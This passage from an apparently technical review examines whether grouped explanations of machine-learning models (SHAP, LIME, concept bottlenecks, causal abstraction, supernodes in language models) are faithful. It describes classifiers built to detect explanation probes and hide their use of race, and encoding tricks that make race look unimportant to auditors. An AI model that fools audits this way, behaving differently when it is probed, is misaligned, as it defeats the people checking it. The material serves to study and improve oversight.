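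The students in the study rejected one of the surrogates even though all of them were readable. They judged the explanations by content, mainly by whether race and gender appeared. This is slightly different from what sceptics usually assume. An explanation that confirms a reader's idea of a proper decision is therefore especially poor evidence of how the model works. This matters for semantic groups because developers choose group names that make sense to readers.

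Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model interactively, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that misleading explanations do more harm when readers can't ask further questions.

### Fooling LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP can miss the rule a model uses on real cases, even though they run the model on many altered versions of an input. The altered inputs often look unlike any real case, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked artificial.

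The experiment used data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German borrowers. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant and community in the test data, and for 91% of the borrowers. SHAP missed the real feature for 84% of defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of borrowers. It did better when the harmless rule combined two features, missing race for 67% of defendants and 71% of communities.

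The classifiers built to fool SHAP gave the intended biased decision on only 75 to 91% of real cases, while those built to fool LIME did so every time. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to defend both methods against the attack.

Few developers try to deceive anyone, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary explanations are wrong. But they show that an attribution depends partly on how the model treats inputs that never occur. Masking whole groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the same is true of grouped permutation.

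### Explanations that change with the encoding

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed explanations by altering only how the data were encoded, not the model. They used steps that any analyst might take, such as sorting ages into bins or merging small categories.

In some of their tests, they retrained the classifier with each new encoding. The classifier used census data on 46,144 people to predict whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000 a year. Binning age moved it by as many as 20 places in SHAP's ranking, and where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. A classifier that sees only coarse age bins may really rely less on age, so these shifts are not evidence against SHAP.

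The tests with a fixed classifier are more troubling. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues divided the range of ages into 12 equal bins and replaced each age with the median age in its bin. The SHAP value fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place. They also used an optimiser to search for bin boundaries that would make age look unimportant. Its boundaries usually pushed age further down the ranking than equal bins did, while at least 88% of the explanations still added up to the classifier's original decision.

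Hwang and colleagues' results for race apply directly to groups, because they add up the SHAP values of the separate columns for each racial category to get a total for race. On data about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and about 98% of the explanations still matched the classifier's decisions. An auditor who saw only the merged version would have little reason to suspect that race mattered.

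Binning can change a feature's contribution by changing the model's input, even when the formula stays the same. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 for each year of age and the average applicant is 45. A 30-year-old's age then contributes −1.5. If the analyst puts everyone under 50 in one bin and represents the bin by the age of 40, the model scores this applicant as a 40-year-old, and the contribution shrinks to −0.5, assuming the average stays at 45.

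*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) makes this point about binning, and adds that a change smaller than the explanation method's random variation is not evidence of an effect. So SHAP may be describing the model correctly for the input it received, and the mistake is to present −0.5 as the effect of the applicant's real age. Anyone who reports a group contribution should say how the columns were encoded, and use the encoding the model uses for its actual decisions.

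### Names for networks that have learned nothing

All of this concerns the numbers in an explanation. The names need separate evidence.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a common way of naming the units inside language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on each of the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's internal activity as a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then read texts that activate a unit and wrote a description of that unit.

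To score the description, the researchers marked words in other texts and asked the language model which marks fitted the description. A good description lets the language model tell words that activate the unit from words that don't. The researchers scored 100 units per autoencoder, then repeated the whole procedure on networks with random parameters.

The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest models. The random networks had learned nothing about language, so a high average score can't show that a named unit reflects something the model learned. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

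Some descriptions of units in random networks could be mistaken for discoveries. One unit responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company, and the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The model also described some units correctly, including one that responded to the word "papers".

Much of the result comes from descriptions that are correct. A random network still gives each word a consistent internal pattern, so an autoencoder can find units that respond to a single word, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as expected if the units became more abstract, but not in random networks. They stress that autoencoders may well find more in trained networks than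 in random ones, and that the average score doesn't show it.

The study only partly supports the claim that almost any group can get a readable name, because most units in the random networks had a real pattern to describe and so were not random groups. A more direct test would have a language model name arbitrary sets of loan columns and see whether readers could tell those names from the names of real groups. The study still weakens some of the evidence behind supernodes, because Arora and colleagues used a similar test to score their descriptions of neuron clusters. It doesn't affect their experiments in switching clusters off.

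### Named scores that carry something else

A number can also reflect more than its name describes. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a model that scores an X-ray for concepts such as "bone spurs" and uses the scores to predict how severe a patient's arthritis is. Concept scores are like group scores because both are single numbers that have human names and feed into the output.

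Researchers soon doubted that the learned concepts matched their names. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the problem using handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to score each remaining digit on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right no more than 50% of the time, but it reached 69%.

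The scores helped to separate odd from even because they were probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is 4" score, so the score records something about the digit's general shape. Researchers call it leakage when a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Leakage occurred even though the network that produced the scores had never seen the odd-or-even labels, so training the concepts separately didn't prevent it.

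Leakage can distort the weights too. Mahinpei and colleagues set a task that depended equally on three independent concepts and trained a model with names for only two. The true yes-or-no values of those two concepts would have allowed a result of 0.875, where 1 is perfect, but the model reached 0.999 because its scores for them also carried information about the third. A weight on either score would therefore partly reflect a concept missing from the explanation.

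*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by the condition

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, $\hat C_i$ is the model's score for concept $i$, $C_i$ is its true value and $Y$ is the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns such differences into scores for whole models. A low score is not enough, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage, at 0.0017 against 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck, predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores are clean, but they don't explain its predictions.

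In the most striking tests, the concept names have nothing to do with the task. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, gave random words as concepts to an existing system that identifies bird species. It came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted model while using only one or two concepts per prediction, so a user would have seen a very short explanation made of irrelevant words. This happened because the system, when labelling photographs, looked for each concept only in those of the species it had assigned to that concept, which made learning a concept almost the same as learning the species.

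Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found a more general version of the problem in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. When they replaced the meaningful concepts with an equal number of random combinations of a network's internal activity, accuracy on everyday photographs was nearly as high. With enough random combinations, the final step can recover the original activity and classify from that. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts match their names.

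They also tested names directly, on artificial images of single objects such as a red striped square. The objects come in 36 kinds, and the correct concepts determine the kind exactly. For each model, they compared the accuracy of its own final step, which had learned to use whatever scores it received, with the accuracy of a rule that treats the concept names as correct.

| Source of the concept labels | Learned final step | Names taken at face value |
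|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, 25% randomly flipped | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correct labels, very different images | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| DINOv3, an image model | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, an image-and-text model | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All six models look perfect or nearly perfect by the usual measure. But in the last one, the names were barely more useful than guessing, which would score 0.03. Random labelling errors did almost no harm because they cancelled out. Systematic errors, such as a labeller reporting a boat wherever it finds water, did much more harm. Names written by a language model could also have systematic errors, since a language model is likely to misname similar columns in similar ways.

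### Replies to the sceptics

Rudin's argument about surrogates doesn't apply to models with built-in groups, because they have no surrogate that could differ from them. Rudin recommends interpretable models for this reason, and argues that they need not be less accurate. For example, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

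This reply supports the scores themselves but doesn't show that their names are accurate. Concept bottleneck models also have named scores built in, and those scores leak, meaning they carry information beyond the named concept. The risk is smaller for groups of table columns, because a network that receives only the repayment columns can't read the salary column. It can still pick up whatever the repayment columns reveal about salary or age, and a gate that reads every column, like the one in InterpretCC, is another possible source of leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose training each score to keep only the information relevant to its own concept. This may reduce accuracy, since *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some models perform much worse when they have to rely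 on the named concepts alone.

Names can also be tested, and some pass. In the tests on artificial images, a model trained on correct labels for the right kind of image scored 1.00 when its names were taken at face value. When De Santis and colleagues had the bird system look for every concept in every photograph, real concepts did slightly better than random words as long as each prediction used few concepts. Their own method, which names concepts found inside a trained network, did better still with three to five concepts per prediction, but its advantage over random words disappeared at ten or more. So the choice of names matters, at least when the explanation is short. An equivalent test for a loan model would check whether people can predict a group's score for new applicants better from its name than from the name of a random group.

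The last reply is that an explanation can leave things out and still be used to predict what a model will do. Rudin's argument is about surrogates, which are meant to imitate the model, whereas masking a group of features only measures the group's effect on the model's predictions. Rudin would prefer to call the result a summary of those predictions, which is a fair name. Such summaries could also have helped the law students. The bail model's rules used race explicitly, so changing only the recorded race would have changed the prediction for some defendants. No one could have predicted that from the surrogate that 88% of its readers found reassuring.

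## What a grouped explanation must get right to be faithful

The four positions disagree partly because they hold explanations to different standards. Arnaudo and colleagues tested whether a weighted sum of group scores predicted a judge's verdicts. Rudin objects that a surrogate can reach the same answers as a model for different reasons. An explanation may have to meet any of four standards, roughly from weakest to strongest: matching the model's outputs, giving numbers that add up to the output, predicting the effect of changing a group, and following the same internal steps as the model.

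### Matching the outputs

Developers who fit linear surrogates rely on fidelity. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write LIME's version of it as

$$\frac{1}{|\Delta_x|}\sum_{y \in \Delta_x} \text{Distance}\big(f(y), g(y)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is the surrogate and $\Delta_x$ is a set of inputs close to $x$. A smaller average distance means a better surrogate.

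Geiger and colleagues object that this formula treats each model as a single step from input to output. Two models with identical outputs get the same LIME explanation even if they compute those outputs in different ways, so the explanation can't describe the computation. Fidelity also covers only the tested inputs. The surrogates that hid a bail model's use of race agreed with the model on at least 97% of defendants.

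### Adding up to the output

Users of SHAP rely on a property called completeness, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define for single features. For groups it becomes

$$\sum_G \phi_G = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

so the group contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output over the baseline. Models with built-in groups have a similar property by design, and Havaldar and colleagues gave it as the reason that their topic scores are faithful.

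A complete list of contributions can still mislead someone who wants to know what to change. Suppose a credit model adds one point for each open account up to five and subtracts one point for each account after that. With no accounts as the baseline, a customer with seven accounts gets a contribution of +3, but opening an eighth would lower the score. Another model that adds 3/7 of a point for every account would give the same customer the same +3, but an eighth account would raise the score. Someone who sees only the +3 can't tell whether opening another account would raise or lower the score. A contribution of zero can also mislead, because the first model gives zero to a customer with ten accounts even though an eleventh would lower the score by a point.

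Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. SHAP is complete and also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. They show that for any method with both properties, a user who sees only the attributions can't in general predict better than random guessing whether raising a feature would raise the output. They cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect.

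The theorem describes the worst case over a rich class of models, such as neural networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. It doesn't cover linear models, or models whose training fixes the direction of an effect in advance, as Chen and colleagues' credit model does for the estimate of creditworthiness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, a ranking of every feature can't be both faithful and stable, which is one reason to report correlated features as a group.

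Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide which question they want answered and then run the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs.

### Predicting what happens when a group changes

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build such changes into their definition of faithfulness. It has two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires that for every intervention in a stated family,

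$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the output when somebody runs the model with the intervention, $\hat\Delta$ is the change predicted from the explanation's scores alone, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. Validity requires that the model was trained on the kind of altered state that the intervention produces.

Developers who mask groups in a finished model check whether an explanation's predictions agree with the model's output, but the result depends on which interventions they include. In the function $3x_1x_2x_3$, with groups $A = \{x_1, x_2\}$ and $B = \{x_3\}$, masking $A$, $B$ or both lowers the output by 3. Scores of 3 and 3 predict the effect of masking either group exactly, but predict a fall of 6 when both are masked. The group Shapley values, 1.5 and 1.5, are exact for masking both groups but wrong by 1.5 for masking either alone. Scores of 2 and 2 are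 wrong by 1 in all three cases. No other pair has a smaller worst error across the three cases, so an explanation that adds two scores can't reach a tolerance below a third of the output here. A developer who reports a tolerance should therefore list the interventions used.

The insertion and deletion tests check agreement only loosely, because they depend more on the order of the scores than on their size. Sum-of-Parts did well on these tests for photographs.

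These interventions change the model's inputs rather than the world. An applicant who gets a better-paid job may also repay loans on time, and both changes would affect the next decision. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe such real-world effects only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet both conditions. Before the output layer, it has a layer of named concepts from a library of over 33,000. Each candidate word's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that belongs to no named concept. Deleting one concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount, so the tolerance for this intervention is zero. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that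 used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Exact agreement doesn't rule out leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, yet its score would still correctly predict the effect of changing the concept. They also require the developer to report the remainder, since an explanation can add up perfectly even when the named concepts account for little of the total.

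### Masked inputs the model never trained on

Validity is harder to achieve for groups than for single features. Suppose each column of a loan dataset is blank in 5% of rows, independently of the others. The model trains on many rows in which any given column is blank, but a group of ten columns would be entirely blank in only about one row in ten trillion. If a developer masks the whole group, the model has to extrapolate. Filling in averages instead causes the same problem, because many applicants are close to average on one column but perhaps none are on all ten.

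Copying another applicant's values for the whole group, as grouped permutation does, is usually better, though the copied values may conflict with the rest of the application. Masking one column at a time can leave an applicant with late payments on record but a loan count of zero. Masking the whole group avoids contradictions within the group but removes more information at once. The replacement values determine whether the result is further from the training data.

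Retraining without the group avoids the strange inputs, but the result describes a new model. Training with masks from the start makes it possible to test the same model that makes the decisions. During training, Steerling-8B has to restore hidden words, and the masking rate $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If every rate is equally likely and training hides each word independently, the probability of hiding all ten words of a group is

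$$\int_0^1 t^{10}\,dt = \frac{1}{11}$$

This is far higher than one in ten trillion. But a run that hides all ten words probably has a high masking rate, and on average it also hides eleven-twelfths of the other words. The model still rarely trains on inputs where one group is missing and everything else is present. A developer who chooses six groups before training can fix this by masking whole groups at random. Six groups give only 64 possible patterns, so the model can train on each of them many times.

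Masked training is no help with a finished model that never had it, because further training would change the model.

### SHAP values for features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the effects of interventions. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in terms of 32,768 features. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each increase favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

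For 116 features, they compared two sets of scores with the measured effects. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values modestly tracked how much a feature mattered (0.256) but not whether it made the text more positive or more negative. The probe's weights tracked direction (0.410) but not size. Only these two values were statistically distinguishable from zero. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP did about as well on size (0.279) and no better on direction (−0.157).

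The failure on direction probably has a simple cause. For a linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the probe, $\bar x_j$ is its average over the reviews under study and $\mu_j$ is its average over the background reviews. Both sets of reviews were random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance, and so is its sign. A regulator who averages signed group contributions, with typical applicants as the baseline, would have the same problem. The weight keeps its sign because it doesn't depend on this difference.

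SHAP values for individual reviews avoid the averaging and did better, though the relation was still weak. Among the features active in a given review, these values had a correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.311 for the averages.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences with a known change in sentiment. When they added a sentiment phrase, SHAP scored 0.792 at picking out the features that responded, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, it scored only 0.520. SHAP agreed fairly well with two similar methods, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.62, but none of the three matched the measured effects well.

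The study is a harsh test of SHAP, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions change GPT-2, and a feature that matters to the probe may not matter to GPT-2. The study also covers only one small model and one task, and when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The results are stronger evidence that attributions need checking against interventions than of SHAP's general performance.

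### Matching the model's internal steps

Two neural networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, so researchers who study the inside of networks often want more than correct predictions about altered inputs. Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to define when a simple model is a correct summary of a detailed one. The summary can ignore some variables, merge others into groups, and merge a group's possible values into a smaller set. Grouped explanations do all three when they leave out columns, form groups and give each group a score.

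The requirement is that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening:

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(M_I)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the detailed model and $M^*$ is the explanation. An intervention $I$ on the model is matched by an intervention $\omega(I)$ on the explanation. The function $\tau$ turns the model's state into group scores, and "Solve" means running the model.

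The loan model computes $\text{score} = 2R - 2L + S$. An explanation with two groups, repayment history ($H = R - L$) and salary ($S$), computes $2H + S$. Applicant A has a late payment, no repaid loan and a good salary, so $R = 0$, $L = 1$, $S = 1$, and the model outputs −1. If somebody changes the history to $R = 1$ and $L = 0$, the model outputs 3 and $H$ becomes 1. Changing $H$ directly from −1 to 1 in the explanation gives the same output, $2 + 1 = 3$.

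The explanation and the model disagree if the group's score is the number of entries on the record, $R + L$. This score is 1 both before and after the change, so the explanation's output stays the same while the model's output rises by 4.

Both interventions so far have changed only the inputs. Now suppose a network computes the loan score with two internal units, $p = 2R + S$ and $q = 2L$, and outputs $p - q$. The explanation $2H + S$ gives the correct score for every applicant and every change to the inputs. To test whether the network has an internal quantity that works like $H$, a researcher can run it on applicant B, who has a repaid loan, no late payment and a low salary, and copy the values of the relevant units into the run for applicant A. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. With B's history and A's salary, the explanation gives 3, but copying $p$ gives 0,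 copying $q$ gives 1, and copying both gives 2. No choice of units works, because $p$ mixes loans repaid with salary.

This failure matters to an engineer who wants to edit the network to remove the influence of repayment history, because the network has no separate part to remove. An applicant has no reason to care about it, since the explanation still predicts the effect of any change to the application.

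Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A common measure is interchange intervention accuracy. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's internal state with the state it has on another input, and makes the matching swap in the explanation. The accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the explanation produce the same output.

### Mappings that fit anything

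The example network passes if the researcher may use a more complicated mapping. Each value of $p$, from 0 to 3, comes from only one combination of $R$ and $S$. A decoder can therefore recover both, swap in B's history, and compute the new values $p = 3$ and $q = 0$, which give the required 3. No linear mapping can do this, because any linear combination of the two units that includes $R$ also includes $S$. Since the decoder had to separate history from salary, it is doubtful that the network itself does.

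*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every possible output, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps.

They also showed this in practice, with a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm under test finds the correct name from the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random parameters, which can't do the task at all. With linear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it rose during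 training roughly as the model got better at the task.

The result is a serious objection to causal abstraction with unrestricted mappings, but two defences remain: testing the mapping on new material and allowing only simple mappings. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on different names from those used to train it, accuracy was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model, though researchers have found such forms in small networks trained to repeat sequences. A linear mapping is therefore a reasonable default, but it could miss non-linear variables.

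Explanations of table columns leave less room for this trick, because the developer decides which columns belong to each group before testing anything. After that, the developer can choose only how to compute the group's score.

### Equal scores, nearly equal outputs

Causal abstraction implies a test for grouped explanations that doesn't require access to the inside of the model. If an explanation reduces each group to one score $s_k$, it can't distinguish two applicants who have the same score in every group. The model should therefore give them nearly the same output:

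$$s_k(x) = s_k(x') \text{ for every group } k \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

Geiger and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet can share a score because the bird treats them alike. The score $R - L$ meets the same condition. It is equal for an applicant with both a repaid loan and a late payment and one with neither, and the model gives them the same output if their salaries match. The average of $R$ and $L$ does not meet the condition, because it is 0.5 both for an applicant with only a repaid loan and for one with only a late payment, and their outputs differ by 4.

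*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a closely related property, consistency, as the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction. The paper notes that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because two inputs with identical SHAP values must have identical totals and therefore identical predictions. Group Shapley values are perfectly consistent for the same reason, even if the groups are badly chosen. The test is informative only if it uses scores computed from each group's own inputs without running the full model, such as an average of the group's columns or the output of its expert network.

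The test can expose a gate that reads every column. In the loan model where the repayment expert always outputs −1 and the salary expert always outputs +1, every applicant gets the same two scores, but the model approves some and refuses others. Neither score shows the gate's use of salary.

To find out which group is at fault, a developer can change one group at a time. For example, they can replace an applicant's repayment columns with those of someone who has the same repayment score, then run the model again. If the output changes a lot, the score leaves out something the model uses, unless the new columns are inconsistent with the rest of the application.

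Exact ties are rare when scores are continuous, so the developer has to compare applicants with similar scores. The developer also needs a baseline for the differences between their outputs, and a natural choice is the typical difference between two random applicants. If the outputs of applicants with similar scores differ almost as much as those of random pairs, the scores leave out most of what drives the model. Repeating the test with matched random groups of features would show whether the named groups do any better than arbitrary ones.

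A score can also pass by being too detailed. If it packs all ten columns of a group into one long number, no two applicants share a score, so the test finds nothing wrong. Relatedly, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify an explanation system from its behaviour unless many inputs share each explanation. They also show that the outcome of such a test depends on the population. An animal classifier's explanations can leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. For the same reason, a bank that starts lending to students should test its groups again.

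Passing the test shows only that the group scores carry enough information to predict the output. The model could still combine them in a way that no weighted sum can express.

### Which position meets which standard

| Position | Matches outputs | Adds up | Predicts changes to groups | Matches internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the groups in | Exactly | Exactly | Exactly for removing a group's contribution, but not always for changing its inputs | Down to the group contributions, but not inside the expert networks |
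| Measure groups in a finished model | Surrogates do, to a degree the developer can measure | Shapley values do | For the changes the developer measured, if the model trained on similar inputs | Untested |
| Group by effect | Closely, if few interactions cross group boundaries | Exactly, if no interactions cross them | Same condition, and the altered inputs must be familiar | Partly, for neuron clusters that researchers have switched off |

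Chen and colleagues' credit model meets all four standards, which is better than the first row suggests, because anyone can follow each step from the columns to the final risk and recompute the risk after a change. InterpretCC and Sum-of-Parts don't meet all four, because their group weights depend on the whole input. Removing a group's contribution has a predictable effect in both, but changing that group's columns or pixels can also change the weights of other groups.

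For models that are already trained, masking a group is the most direct way to learn what it does, and Shapley values computed from the same runs don't replace it. Masking's main weakness is validity, because most of these models never trained on inputs with whole groups missing. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with Llama, switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster changed the answers in the direction its label suggests, but Llama didn't train with that cluster switched off, so the experiments have the same weakness.

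Sceptics offer no grouped explanations, but their objections call for different standards. The misleading bail surrogates fail the third standard, which can be shown without access to the model's internals. Rudin's complaint that a surrogate can be right for the wrong reasons is harder to answer, because that would require comparing the surrogate with the model's internal steps.

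## Whether features with similar meanings have similar effects

Grouping features by meaning assumes that a model treats features with similar meanings alike. The loan score $2R - 2L + S$ violates that assumption, but it is an invented example, so it doesn't show how often real models violate it.

### Choosing the comparison

Masking almost any large group of features changes a model's output, so a large change doesn't show that the features belong together. Researchers need another grouping to compare with the named one, and their choice determines what the result can show:

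- Random groups of the same size show whether the named groups carry any information about the model. Inside a network, the random features should also come from the same layers. This is a matched random control.
- Groups of equally influential features show whether the named groups do well only because their members are powerful.
- Groups formed by function show whether meaning is a good way to divide the features or merely better than chance.

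A small calculation illustrates the idea. For each feature $i$, let $e_i$ list how much the feature adds to the output on each input, as measured by masking it. Two features have similar effects if their lists point in similar directions, so one possible score for a grouping is the average cosine similarity over $P$, the set of feature pairs that share a group:

$$W = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

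For the loan score, the calculation counts each of the eight possible applicants once and uses 0 as the baseline. The cosine is −0.5 for $R$ and $L$, 0.5 for $R$ and $S$, and −0.5 for $L$ and $S$. The average for a random pair of columns is about −0.17, so grouping by meaning, at −0.5, does worse than chance.

With hundreds of features, a developer could shuffle them many times among groups of the same sizes and count how many shuffled groupings score as well as the grouping by meaning. This score suits features that the model uses in similar ways. For features that it uses in combination, the developer would have to count the interactions between features in different groups.

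### Grouping written descriptions inside a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, come close to grouping by meaning alone. They study Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, through transcoders, which re-express the network's internal steps as features that are mostly inactive. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature in an attribution graph, using five texts that strongly activate the feature and the words that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. The descriptions therefore include some information about function.

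GPT-5 mini then sorts the descriptions into supernodes in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, names some groups and assigns features to them, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50. Each feature joins an existing group, stays ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

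A graph of about 585 features costs roughly 60 cents, whereas annotating one by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

Patel and colleagues compared the groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. For each group, a language model wrote one description based on the descriptions of its members. Given that description, a judge model had to pick out the only group member among ten features (feature detection) and the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the group (text detection).

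| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| By GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | not applicable |

Both kinds of named group are far easier to recognise than random ones. GPT-5 mini's lead over people in feature detection is weaker evidence, because it formed its groups from the same kind of written description that the judge reads. The judge also does better than chance on random groups, probably because the feature it has to find helped to shape the group's description. More importantly, neither test changes anything inside Gemma, so two features with the same description and opposite effects would pass both.

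In a further experiment, Patel and colleagues did change the model's internal activity. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas and its state capital, half about American states and half about countries. In 97 of them, the method produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Two of the three failures had relevant features that the method left ungrouped, and the third had no relevant features. Setting the intermediate group's activity to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability, including on questions that Gemma originally got wrong.

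This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the features within a group have similar effects. A group can favour the right answer overall even if some of its features have no effect or the opposite effect. The main text also doesn't report steering random groups for comparison.

The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. A test in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) suggests why. They recorded how strongly features in Gemma respond at the equals sign in all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers. A feature for "the first number is 5" would respond only to the ten sums that start with 5. A description such as "addition" fits both that feature and one for "the first number is 8", although the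 two should lead to different answers.

### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested named groups of features against random features and against equally influential ones. They also studied Gemma-2-2B, but grouped features by their responses to a few test prompts instead of by written descriptions.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five probe prompts on related facts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then group features by where they respond. The rules put a feature that always responds to "Texas" in a group called "Texas". Another feature seems at first to respond to "is", but across the probes it also responds to "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so the rules put it in a separate group called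 "Say (capital)". The group names have clear meanings, but the rules form the groups from the features' behaviour, so this isn't a pure test of grouping by meaning.

Birardi and Paulo test the groups by trying to make the model give the answer for another state. They suppress the groups for the original city, state and capital, and amplify the corresponding groups from the other state's graph. A swap succeeds if the new capital appears in the text the model generates. The 50 states form 2,450 ordered pairs. They run similar tests on who wrote the book with a given character, who founded the company that makes a given product, and what a painter's first name is.

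For each swap, the matched random control has the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant named groups. The influence control takes the most influential features in the graph until their total influence equals that of the named groups. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps:

| Domain | Named groups, best variant | Random | Equal influence | Named groups, fixed settings | Random, fixed settings |
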